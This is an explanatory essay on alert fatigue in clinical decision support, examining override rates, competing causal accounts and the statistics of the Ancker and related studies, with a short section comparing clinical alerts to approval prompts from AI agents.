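# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support, and what it implies for approval prompts in AI systems

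## What clinical alerts are, and what is meant by alert fatigue

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or advice about the patient they are treating, usually inside the electronic health record. Any such message is called an alert. Clinicians dismiss most alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, stop giving any of them proper attention, including the few that matter. A similar problem has emerged more recently with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They often stop to ask for permission before they act, and the user may face a long run of these requests.

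### One visit, two alerts

A family doctor sees a 70-year-old man about a chest infection in October. When she opens his record, a box appears because he has not had this year's flu vaccine. This is a reminder, an alert that recommends care not yet given. She closes it to deal with the infection. A few minutes later she enters a prescription for an antibiotic, and a second box appears because the antibiotic can strengthen the effect of warfarin, the blood thinner he already takes, and so raise his risk of bleeding. This is a drug alert, a warning about a prescription the clinician is entering. She knows he takes warfarin, plans a clotting test for later in the week, and continues with the prescription.

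Both boxes were interruptive alerts, which she had to answer or dismiss before she could go on working. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, contrast these with passive alerts, the icons and flags that a clinician has to notice and look into. She overrode both boxes, meaning that she dismissed them and carried on. Ordering the vaccine or changing the antibiotic would have counted as accepting the alert.

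Researchers who work from computer logs usually have to treat a click as acceptance. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders that the reminder pointed to. This measure would include a doctor who opened the orders but ordered nothing, and exclude one who closed the reminder but gave the recommended vaccine anyway.

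If the man comes back in November and the same doctor sees the same flu reminder, Ancker and colleagues would call it a repeated alert, because the same clinician got the same alert for the same patient within the same year. In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) studied a hospital campus in Singapore where an alert about urinary catheters left in for too long appeared every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. It appeared more than 30 times for the average patient.

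Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish bedside monitor alarms from alerts because an alarm comes from a device that is measuring the patient (or from a faulty sensor), while an alert comes from a rule, an order or a predictive model. The two require different responses, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

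### How often clinicians override alerts

In a classic 2006 review of 17 papers on safety warnings in electronic prescribing, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Alerts about serious overdoses were an exception, with 27% overridden. One paper also had lower rates for drug interactions (35%) and contraindications (43%), though the reviewers attributed these to how that paper sorted its alerts.

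The override rates in that review come from papers published between 2000 and 2004, but more recent rates for drug alerts are near the top of that range or above it. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026). Clinicians at the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) overrode 95% of about 4.4 million medication alerts. The software there generated 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients.

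A high number of alerts does not explain such rates in any simple way. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted only about 8 interaction alerts per 100 drug orders at another Saudi hospital, yet doctors there overrode 92% of them. The comparison is loose, since one count covers every kind of medication alert and the other only interactions. But van der Sijs and colleagues also looked for a link between the relative number of alerts and the share overridden across their studies and saw none, though they thought they might have had too few studies.

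Clinicians override other alerts less often. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that they overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. They overrode only 37% of 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear those drugs, according to the data in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The override rate therefore depends heavily on which alerts one counts. None of these percentages shows how many of the overrides were mistakes, and some were not, since the doctor with the warfarin patient had a decent reason to override her drug alert.

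### Four accounts of why acceptance falls

Researchers have at least four ideas about what goes wrong, and they lead to different repairs.

Ancker and colleagues use "cognitive overload" to mean that a clinician receives a large amount of information without the time or mental capacity to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. If overload is the cause, the family doctor closes the flu reminder because she has too much else to deal with before the next patient. Clinicians should then accept a smaller share of alerts as their patients get more complicated and as the number of alerts per visit rises. The effect should also be immediate, so a newly hired doctor on a hectic first morning would miss as much as a veteran, and both would do better on a quiet afternoon. Overload can be reduced by removing uninformative alerts or by lightening and simplifying clinicians' work.

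Repeated exposure is enough to desensitise people to an alert, even when few other alerts compete for their attention. They respond best when the alert is new, and less as they grow used to it. Acceptance should therefore peak soon after launch and then decline, on quiet days as well as busy ones, even if the alert is always right. Hospitals could respond by retiring old alerts or by changing how an alert looks so that it seems new again. Some of the 20 Australian junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed described something close to this. They would pay more attention for a time after a mistake or a change of role, and then, in one doctor's words, "after a while, you desensitize yourself again".

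In the habit account, the failure comes even earlier, because the doctor does not read the alert at all. Baysari, Tariq and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that cues in the environment trigger clinicians to override alerts automatically, with little conscious intention. They noted that researchers had long treated a high override rate as the sign of a poor alert, an inference that holds only if clinicians read the alert and found it irrelevant.

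Wang and colleagues tried to put a number on habit, using the catheter alert. They gave each doctor a habit strength, H, which started at 0 when the hospital introduced the alert and changed after every response:

H(next) = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate, tested at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.65. One alert that is not dismissed then lowers H only to about 0.59, so a habit is slow to undo under this formula. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and 72.5% of the alerts were closed in under three seconds. A higher H was associated with higher odds of dismissing the next alert among both interns and senior specialists.

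Wang and colleagues claim only an association, and habit may not explain it. H is in effect a running average of what the doctor did before. A doctor with a sound reason to leave a catheter in on Monday often has the same reason on Tuesday, and sensible dismissals raise H as much as thoughtless ones. The speed of the dismissals doesn't show that habit is the cause either, since the alert carried the same guideline each time and a doctor who has seen it twenty times knows what it says. Many of the doctors in the Australian interviews said that they recognised familiar alerts by their titles, colours and layout, which they found quick and effective, and that they often did not feel fatigued by them.

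If habit is nonetheless the main cause, more accurate alerts will not help much by themselves, because clinicians won't read far enough to notice the improvement. Designers would instead need to change the cue that triggers the habit. Wang and colleagues suggest giving rare, high-risk alerts a distinct appearance and changing the interface from time to time.

Clinicians may also have learned how often the alerts are useful. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other settings showing that people respond less to an alarm that is often false as they learn, consciously or not, that it is unreliable. They also mention probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so proves useful. If this explanation is right, acceptance should depend on the share of alerts that warrant action, not on how many there are or how long they have been in use. A doctor would heed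 most of twenty useful alerts a day but ignore two useless ones a week. The remedy would be for hospitals to suppress warnings that are usually wrong or trivial.

Clinicians' own reports give some support to this. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, the most important reason for overriding was a poor signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that the alert was not serious, was irrelevant or had come up before. (The reviewers called this alert fatigue, which shows how loosely the term is used.) The painkiller warnings are also consistent with it. Clinicians overrode 60% of them when the patient already had such a drug on record but, by subtraction, only 37 of the remaining 949, or about 4%. These clinicians were evidently distinguishing between cases, although patients with an earlier prescription may also have set off more repeat warnings.

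It can be reasonable for a doctor to learn that most alerts don't matter, but dangerous to ignore them as a result. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts deserve action, and a doctor who has stopped reading them follows 10 roughly at random. On average, she will follow only one of the ten that matter. A colleague who reads every alert and follows exactly the right ten has the same 10% acceptance rate.

All four accounts may be true together, and each could explain why doctors accept fewer alerts when more of them are repeats. A repeated alert gives the doctor one more thing to sort, adds another exposure, reinforces the habit of clicking to dismiss, and usually contains nothing new to the doctor. The Ancker study of more than a million alerts found that acceptance fell as repeats became more common, but that finding alone does not identify the cause.

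### The missing measure

With this many possible causes, researchers need some way to test whether fatigue is present at all. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026) looked for one in existing systematic reviews. The researchers reasonably expected these reviews to define the field's central term, and had to widen their search when this turned out to be wrong. Of the 22 reviews they eventually included, only one gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning a stated rule for deciding when it is present. That definition used the number of alerts as a proxy, which measures the supposed cause of fatigue but cannot show whether anyone stopped paying attention.

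The reviews mostly reported measures that are available from logs. Twelve reported the quantity of alerts, 10 reported override rates, and 10 reported acceptance rates. Three reported inappropriate overrides, which are those that experts judge to have been a mistake for that patient. This measure bears most directly on harm, but it requires someone to read the charts, and Ancker and colleagues, for instance, had far too many alerts to check by hand.

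Ray and colleagues propose a test for fatigue that uses only override rates. If clinicians are fatigued, they should override different kinds of alert at much the same rate, because they have stopped telling them apart. In a study they cite, interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. To them this suggests that doctors misjudged those alerts or that the alerts were badly designed, in which case showing fewer of them might help less than making the danger clearer. The allergy alerts from 2023 look much more like fatigue on this test, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. But the test is suggestive at best, because the rates would also be similar if doctors had learned that allergy alerts are seldom worth acting on, and the most common reactions behind the overridden alerts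 were itching, rash and nausea.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The fall must be statistically significant and remain after allowing for other influences on how people respond. Appropriate responses include justified overrides as well as heeding warnings that deserved it. If a group of doctors responded appropriately to 90 alerts in 100 over their first few months with a new system, then slipped to 75 and stayed there, that would indicate fatigue on this measure. If the same doctors accepted fewer alerts only because the alerts had got worse, their appropriate responses need not fall. One busy month in the flu season would not count as fatigue, since the fall has to last.

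Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical and say that it needs testing. It would be laborious, because somebody must judge the responses. It also requires a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital that has run the same alerts for ten years no longer has. The measure assumes that alerts take time to accumulate before they do damage, an assumption that Ray and colleagues make only "for now". A clinician overwhelmed by alerts from the first day would show no decline, so the measure would not detect any fatigue.

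Newton and colleagues worry instead that fatigue is a state of mind, which clicks measure poorly. The doctors they interviewed described something that came in degrees and varied with mood, shift and experience, and Newton and colleagues want researchers to ask clinicians directly as well as count clicks. That seems right, but the patient's safety depends on what the doctor does, tired or not, and a doctor who feels fine while dismissing every alert is the more worrying case.

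### Accepting an alert and approving a prompt

An approval prompt is a request from an AI system for a person's permission before it takes an action. Accepting a clinical alert usually stops or changes the planned action, whereas approving a prompt lets it go ahead. When the family doctor accepts the warfarin alert, she changes the prescription, but when a programmer approves an agent's request to delete a folder, the agent deletes it. Approving a prompt therefore corresponds to overriding an alert, after which the antibiotic is prescribed as planned.

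When people stop reading, they therefore accept fewer clinical alerts but approve more prompts. A fall in alert acceptance from 20% to 10% could reflect the same loss of attention as a rise in prompt approval from 80% to 90%. Approval prompts are most like drug alerts, which interrupt an action the clinician is about to take. Overriding a vaccine reminder leaves something undone, and approval prompts have no obvious equivalent.

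Approval rates for AI prompts are hard to interpret for the same reason as override rates for clinical alerts. Doctors who override 95% of their alerts may be careless, or the alerts may be bad. Similarly, a person who approves 95% of prompts may be clicking without looking, or may be closely watching an agent that rarely proposes anything harmful. Approving a harmful action is the equivalent of inappropriately overriding an alert, and the approval rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

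## The Ancker study of more than a million alerts

Ancker and colleagues tested two of the four explanations for falling acceptance, cognitive overload and desensitisation. Their data came from the Institute for Family Health, a network of health centres in and around New York City that provides safety-net care to people who might otherwise go without. Most earlier research had covered drug alerts in teaching hospitals, so a large collection of reminders from ordinary family practice was new. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit, and more repeats, accepted a smaller share of them, but it is harder to tell how much of that was due to fatigue.

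### How the study worked

The records run from January 2010 to June 2013 and cover 112 clinicians: 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners (nurses with further training who can diagnose and prescribe). Over 430,803 visits, they received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts, or about three reminders per visit and three drug alerts every four visits. The drug alerts all concerned interactions or allergies. Ancker and colleagues excluded other types of drug alert because clinicians overrode them at very high rates.

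Many of the reminders concerned vaccines, cancer screening or tests for patients with diabetes, but some, such as a reminder to record which type of asthma a patient had, served official quality targets. The reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened the record, which may have been a poor moment. One of the Australian doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed objected to alerts at this point because doctors usually open a chart to do something else.

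Ancker and colleagues had no validated way to measure overload from such records, so they devised their own measures, and the clinicians on the team judged whether these looked sensible. They measured the amount of work by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year. They measured its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and a comorbidity score, which reflects how many kinds of illness the clinician's patients had. They used the share of alerts that were repeats to estimate the share that were uninformative. The drug-alert analysis also included laboratory tests and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders) per visit. They could not include those two measures in the reminder analysis because accepting a reminder often meant opening an order set.

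They then fitted negative binomial models, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. In outline, the model is:

log(expected acceptances) = log(alerts received) + b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is one of the measures, such as reminders per visit. Raising e to the power of b gives the incidence rate ratio (IRR), which is one acceptance rate divided by another. An IRR of 0.70 for reminders per visit means clinicians with one more reminder per visit had a 30% lower acceptance rate, with the other measures held fixed.

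The study covers more than a million alerts, but its analysis compares clinicians by their average acceptance rates. The yearly counts of clinicians (55, 70, 90 and 87) add up to 302, so the models used at most about 300 yearly averages from 112 people. Ancker and colleagues accounted for clinicians who appeared in several years when they calculated their confidence intervals.

### More reminders, lower acceptance

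These are the main adjusted results from Ancker and colleagues, as IRRs with 95% confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no association.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
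| Repeats a larger share of that type of alert, by 5 percentage points | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |
| One more point of average comorbidity | 0.49 (0.23–1.03) | 0.37 (0.05–2.74) |
| Nurse practitioner rather than physician | 0.79 (0.57–1.10) | 4.56 (1.72–12.06) |

The main result is the 0.70 in the top row. It describes a relative drop, so if clinicians who average three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, similar clinicians who average four would accept 14%. In the raw figures, clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit also accepted a smaller share than those below it, 15.8% compared with 26.7%.

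The association with repeats is about as large when scaled to the actual differences between clinicians. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for a clinician at the lower quartile and 35.1% for one at the upper quartile. Acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in repeats, so it would be about a third lower at the upper quartile. The comorbidity result looks larger than it is because it is given per whole point, which is far more than the usual difference between clinicians. Acceptance would be about 13% lower at the upper quartile (0.4) than at the lower (0.2), and even that difference could be due to chance.

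The number of visits per year made no detectable difference, so Ancker and colleagues concluded that there was no sign of an effect of workload itself. Annual visits are a weak test of overload, though, because they mostly distinguish full-time from part-time clinicians. A doctor with 600 visits a year can be as rushed on a given morning as a colleague with 2,300. The records contained nothing about time pressure, interruptions or noise.

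Some of these details are lost in summaries of the result. In its 2017 summary of Ancker and colleagues' study, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality wrote on its patient-safety website that clinicians were more likely to override alerts when there were several per patient. It did not mention that this finding applied to reminders and not to drug alerts. It also said the researchers recommended fewer alerts per patient, when they had proposed that the same clinician should stop being shown the same alert for the same patient. The study's models mainly compare clinicians who received many reminders with others who received few, but the paper's own abstract says that clinicians "became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them", which sounds like a change in each clinician over time.

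### Drug alerts and an odd pattern

Physicians accepted 0.2% of their drug alerts and nurse practitioners 0.9%. If the average was around 0.3%, clinicians accepted only about 1,000 of the 326,203. Acceptance was so close to zero that it had hardly any room to fall (a floor effect). The estimate for volume was 1.39, but its interval runs from 0.44 to 4.39, so one more drug alert per visit might be associated with less than half the acceptance or more than four times as much. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether more drug alerts lower acceptance. The estimate for repeats (0.84) is similar to the one for reminders but less certain.

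Acceptance can be higher than this. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Those practices had screened out unimportant alerts. Other differences between the clinics could have contributed to the higher rate, but a doctor who accepts two alerts in a thousand may be receiving very poor alerts.

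In the two strangest results, clinicians who received more alerts of one type were more likely to accept the other type. One more drug alert per visit was associated with nearly twice the acceptance of reminders (1.91), and more reminders per visit were associated with higher acceptance of drug alerts (1.49). If all alerts drew on one limited supply of attention, acceptance should have fallen. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, explains the first association. That association was clear only after adjustment for the other measures; before adjustment, it was much weaker, at 1.17 (0.80–1.72).

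If a hidden difference between clinicians or their patients can nearly double acceptance in one comparison, another could account for some of the headline 30% drop.

### What happened when an alert came back

For the median clinician, repeats made up 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts. The abstract reverses the two, giving one-third for reminders and one-quarter for drug alerts, but the results and discussion sections both give the larger share for drug alerts.

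Ancker and colleagues also found that when clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

The 87.9% is weak evidence that a habit formed, because clinicians overrode about 80% of all reminders. The difference from the overall rate was larger after a first acceptance, when clinicians accepted 48.1% of later reminders, four times the 12.1% they accepted after a first override. That gap would also appear if some clinicians generally like reminders, some reminders are generally worth accepting, or some patients are generally willing. As with the catheter alert, a sound reason for dismissing a reminder often still holds the next time.

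It is also unsurprising that clinicians overrode half of the repeat reminders that followed an acceptance. Opening the order set counted as accepting, so a doctor might have looked at the orders, decided against them and then seen the reminder again. Some diabetes tests were due every quarter, so a repeat within the year could be a new and sensible request.

Repeated drug alerts often add little. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower when the patient had already received the drug (odds ratio 0.03). A doctor renewing a prescription that the patient has taken for months without trouble has better evidence than the alert provides. Ancker and colleagues cite this result as a sign that alerts at renewal may give the prescriber no useful information. It supports their proposal to cut repeats, whether or not clinicians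 are tired of alerts.

### Six new reminders

To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. A reminder qualified if it stayed in use for at least six months and at least 10 clinicians saw it five or more times each. Only six reminders qualified, and 46 clinicians saw them.

Only the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed the early peak and decline expected from desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues reasonably attributed this to the season, since patients seen late in winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, while the remaining three showed no clear trend. The researchers concluded that desensitisation did not explain the overrides.

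Six reminders are too few to show that. Some clinicians never accepted a given reminder in a given month, so the monthly rates were erratic. The researchers also could not adjust for each clinician contributing many months of data. They argued that stricter statistics would not have changed their conclusion. Stricter statistics would not have revealed a new decline, but they would have widened the uncertainty and left more room for declines that the study missed.

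The test also began at the reminder's launch, when most of the clinicians were already receiving thousands of other reminders a year. Anyone already desensitized to them would not have started with a high response rate that could then decline. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden such an effect. Researchers who followed single alerts elsewhere have recorded declines over months.

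### A fixed number of actions per visit

If the 0.70 is causal, each reminder added to a visit cuts the acceptance rate for all reminders in that visit by 30%. If clinicians also accept 21% of reminders when they see three, which is about the average in the study, they would accept 14.7% when they see four and 7.2% when they see six. As reminders were added, the number accepted per visit, which is the rate multiplied by the number shown, would rise at first and then fall.

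The table compares this with a clinician who acts on an average of 0.63 reminders per visit, however many appear. All of these figures are calculations, not data from the study.

| Reminders shown per visit | Rate if each extra reminder cuts it by 30% | Accepted per visit | Rate if the clinician acts on a fixed number | Accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 0.43 | 63.0% | 0.63 |
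| 2 | 30.0% | 0.60 | 31.5% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 0.63 | 21.0% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 14.7% | 0.59 | 15.8% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.51 | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 7.2% | 0.43 | 10.5% | 0.63 |

If the 30% drop is causal, acceptances per visit peak when a clinic shows about three reminders, and a clinic that shows six gets no more accepted than a clinic that shows one. (The exact peak is at −1/ln 0.70, or 2.8, and the ends of the confidence interval put it between two and five.) That effect would be a strong argument for showing fewer reminders.

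But the acceptance rates in the two scenarios are almost the same around the middle of the table, where most of the clinicians were. If a clinician acts on a fixed number of reminders, going from two to three multiplies her acceptance rate by 0.67, and going from three to four multiplies it by 0.75. Both figures are inside the interval of 0.60 to 0.82. The raw split also fits this scenario, since clinicians on either side of the median would have accepted the same number of reminders per visit if those above it saw about 1.7 times as many as those below.

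If a doctor acts on a fixed number of reminders, her acceptance rate falls as reminders are added, even if she is still paying attention. She might have time for only one extra task in a fifteen-minute visit, so she could read every reminder carefully, choose the most important and leave the rest for next time. Or the patient might have a limited number of needs that a reminder can usefully raise, in which case the doctor is right to dismiss any further reminders.

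The result follows from how the acceptance rate is calculated. The number of reminders a clinician receives is the rate's denominator and also the main component of the measure meant to predict it. The rate would therefore fall as the number of reminders rose, even if that number had no effect on what clinicians did.

The two explanations have different consequences for a clinic that cuts its reminders from six per visit to three. If attention was failing at the rate in the table, clinicians would accept about 20 more reminders per 100 visits. If they were acting on a fixed number per visit, the acceptance rate would double but patients would receive the same care as before. Unlike an average IRR, a plot of acceptances per visit against reminders per visit would help distinguish the two explanations, because acceptances should fall beyond three reminders if attention was failing and stay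 level if clinicians were acting on a fixed number.

### Why some clinicians get more reminders

The number of reminders each clinician received depended on their patients and on what the clinician had done with earlier reminders, not on assignment by the study.

Patients with several chronic illnesses set off more reminders, and they also give the doctor more to do and more reasons to postpone a screening test. The comorbidity score captures some of this, but it is averaged across all of a clinician's patients, so it does not show whether a particular visit was for a sprained ankle or worsening heart failure. A doctor whose patients are poorer or more distrustful of vaccines than a colleague's might also have to dismiss more reminders, and the models would not account for that.

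Earlier decisions matter because a dismissed reminder tends to return. A patient who gets the flu vaccine needs no further reminder that year, but if the doctor dismisses the reminder, it can reappear at the next visit. Clinicians who accept fewer reminders will therefore see more of them, and more of those will be repeats. Low acceptance would then be causing the repetition, although the study is most naturally read as showing the reverse.

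Doctors who see a higher share of repeated reminders can have lower acceptance rates even if repetition has no effect on them. Suppose every patient visits three times in a year, and a reminder appears at each visit until the doctor accepts it. If one doctor accepts half of all reminders, whether new or repeated, 43% of the reminders she sees will be repeats. If another accepts a fifth, again whether new or repeated, 59% of the reminders he sees will be repeats. His share of repeats is higher because he accepts fewer reminders.

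The patients who still need the vaccine after the first round also differ from the rest. Most who were easy to vaccinate have been vaccinated, so repeat reminders are concentrated among people who refused, who had a reason to wait, or whose records wrongly showed the vaccine as missing. A careful clinician should accept fewer reminders for this group. The study could not distinguish careful clinicians from careless ones because nobody reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot conclude that lowering the override rate would prevent mistaken overrides.

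Repeated reminders still take time to close, and one that returns after the patient has already refused wastes that time however attentive the doctor is. That is a good reason to remove such repeats, but the study does not support predicting that clinicians would then pay more attention to the reminders that remain.

### One reminder followed through 55,649 visits

Studying a single reminder avoids several of these problems. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) did this at UCLA's health system in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. When a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression, a passive alert offered the physician a choice of diagnoses to record, a link to guidance and buttons to confirm any action taken. Choosing any of these counted as a response. The data covered 418 physicians and 40,474 patients.

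Murad and colleagues counted how many other reminders appeared in the same visit. Because they measured the response to one reminder, additional reminders could not lower the response rate just by adding to the total number of reminders. Physicians were less likely to respond when three or more other reminders appeared than when none did (adjusted odds ratio 0.78). The estimates hardly changed when the researchers used physician fixed effects to remove stable differences between physicians. This is better evidence that competing reminders draw attention from one another than anything in the New York data.

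The effect is also much smaller. An odds ratio of 0.78 would reduce a response rate of 38% to about 32%. If each additional reminder cut the rate by 30%, three of them would reduce it from 38% to 13%. If physicians had time for only one reminder and chose it at random, three competing reminders would cut the depression reminder's chances by three-quarters. The comparison between the studies is imperfect, because physicians could respond to the depression alert with one click and may have thought it more important than most. Still, it suggests that much of the 30% drop in New York came from differences between clinicians, or from extra reminders that did not deserve acceptance, rather than from competition for attention within the visit.

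Murad and colleagues divided the visits into four groups by how many reminders the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. Competing reminders made a clear difference only in the two middle groups, where the odds ratios were 0.70 and 0.56. They made no significant difference for physicians who had seen fewer than 125 reminders or more than 720. The median clinician in New York received 4,227 reminders a year, or roughly 1,000 every 90 days, and would have been in the highest group.

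That group was the least responsive overall, with odds of responding 62% lower than those of the group with the fewest recent reminders (odds ratio 0.38, interval 0.35 to 0.42). Murad and colleagues treat this cumulative exposure as a measure of fatigue. Its association with response was far stronger than that of competing reminders, but less clearly causal. Recent exposure rose over the same months as responses fell, and the adjustments did not include the date, so other changes at the health system could have contributed to both.

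### Studies that found no link with volume

Several studies found no tendency for clinicians to override a larger share of alerts when there were more of them. The best known is the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which van der Sijs (2009) reprinted in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, her doctoral thesis. Six of the studies in it reported both how many alerts appeared per 100 orders and how many of the alerts clinicians overrode:

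| Alerts per 100 orders | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|
| 11 | 78% |
| 11 | 68% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 30 | 55% |
| 36 | 90% |

The calculated correlation between the columns is about −0.06, which is close to zero. But a comparison of six hospitals and clinics with different software is weak evidence. One site may show a few poorly chosen alerts while another shows many good ones. Comparing those two could show no effect, or the opposite one, even if doctors at both became less attentive as they received more alerts.

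*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) compared physicians within one teaching hospital system, which removes some of that difficulty. Over four days, 461 physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts. The number of alerts a physician received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, and the researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute.

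There are two reasons for caution. The physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day, so the study could not show what happens under a heavy load. The statistics are also puzzling. Bryant and colleagues give a p-value of 0.41, but a correlation of that size among 461 physicians would have a p-value below 0.001. A p-value of 0.41 would fit a sample of about 25 data points, so the researchers may have grouped physicians by how many alerts they received. If they did, the test is much weaker than the number of physicians suggests.

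Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, analyzed a far larger set of 562,799 drug alerts shown to 4,575 staff at a children's hospital in Cincinnati over two years. The share of orders that staff canceled or changed was highest, at 38%, among those who saw 49 alerts in a day. The researchers had expected this share to be smaller on days when staff saw more alerts, and called the result "curious and unexpected".

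Receiving 49 alerts a day is unlikely to be good for concentration. The estimate was not adjusted for who received so many alerts, and Dexheimer and colleagues point out that some specialties, such as cancer care, regularly prescribe doses that break the hospital's general rules. When several alerts appeared together, one click could also count as a response to all of them. Staff changed their orders least often around seven in the morning and most often in the middle of the night. The researchers linked the morning low to the rush of orders during ward rounds, so time pressure may well matter even where the daily number of alerts does not.

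Comparisons between prescribers can also give the opposite result. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who set off more than 20 kidney-related drug alerts over three years overrode 90.5% of them, against an average of 70% among the other 544. But 20 alerts in three years is about one every two months, too few to cause fatigue by number alone. More likely, some doctors regularly prescribe a drug they consider safe for their patients and override the same alert each time.

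These findings conflict with the New York result less than they seem to. They all concern drug alerts, and Ancker and colleagues found no link with volume for drug alerts either. Where clinicians already override more than 90% of alerts, a further loss of attention barely raises the rate. Drug alerts also tend to appear one at a time, with fewer than one per visit in New York and a median of one per ordering session in Cincinnati, whereas reminders appear together when the clinician opens the record.

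Drug alerts and reminders also accumulate for different reasons. A doctor's prescriptions set off drug alerts, so a high number may mean that she treats patients who need risky combinations, or that she makes more mistakes and has more alerts worth heeding. Reminders depend on what has not yet been done for the patient, including everything the doctor has already considered and put off. Acceptance can therefore be lower when there are more reminders but no different when there are more drug alerts, even if the same doctor reads both with the same care.

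## Studies that follow the same clinicians over time

Researchers who compare clinicians with one another cannot easily tell whether those who accept fewer alerts have grown tired of them or always responded that way. Desensitisation and habit both describe changes in a person, so it makes sense to follow the same people for months. The few researchers who have done so mostly studied a single alert. This avoids having to compare different alerts, but other things also change over several months, including which patients still need what the alert recommends.

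### Thirty-six weeks of alerts about one trial

Ancker and colleagues cited one earlier study in support of desensitisation, Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012). It recorded how 178 physicians responded over 36 weeks to an unusual kind of alert, about a clinical trial that needed participants. *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach* describes an earlier version of such an alert, which appeared when a patient's record matched some of the trial's entry criteria. The physician could ignore it or use it to refer an interested patient to the trial's coordinator.

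Physicians responded to about 50% of the clinical trial alerts at first and to 35% in the 36th week, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. In their abstract, Embi and Leonard report a decline of 2.7% "for each advancing time period" but do not say how long a period was. Ancker and colleagues gave it as one week, while Health Data Management and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gave it as two.

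The figures for the start and end of the study show that a week cannot be right. Embi and Leonard used a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the rate, so each fall of 2.7% is a share of the current rate. (If it meant percentage points, 18 falls would have taken the rate from 50% to 1.4%.) Starting from 50%, the two readings give:

One-week periods: 50% × 0.973³⁶ ≈ 19%

Two-week periods: 50% × 0.973¹⁸ ≈ 31%

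Embi and Leonard report that the rate was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks, which fits the second figure and not the first. The actual 35% is a little higher than 31%, perhaps because the decline leveled off towards the end, as Health Data Management reported. Three-week periods would also fit, so the arithmetic rules out only one-week periods, and the evidence for two weeks comes from the press reports. Anyone who takes the figure from Ancker and colleagues will think that the physicians' responses declined twice as fast as they did.

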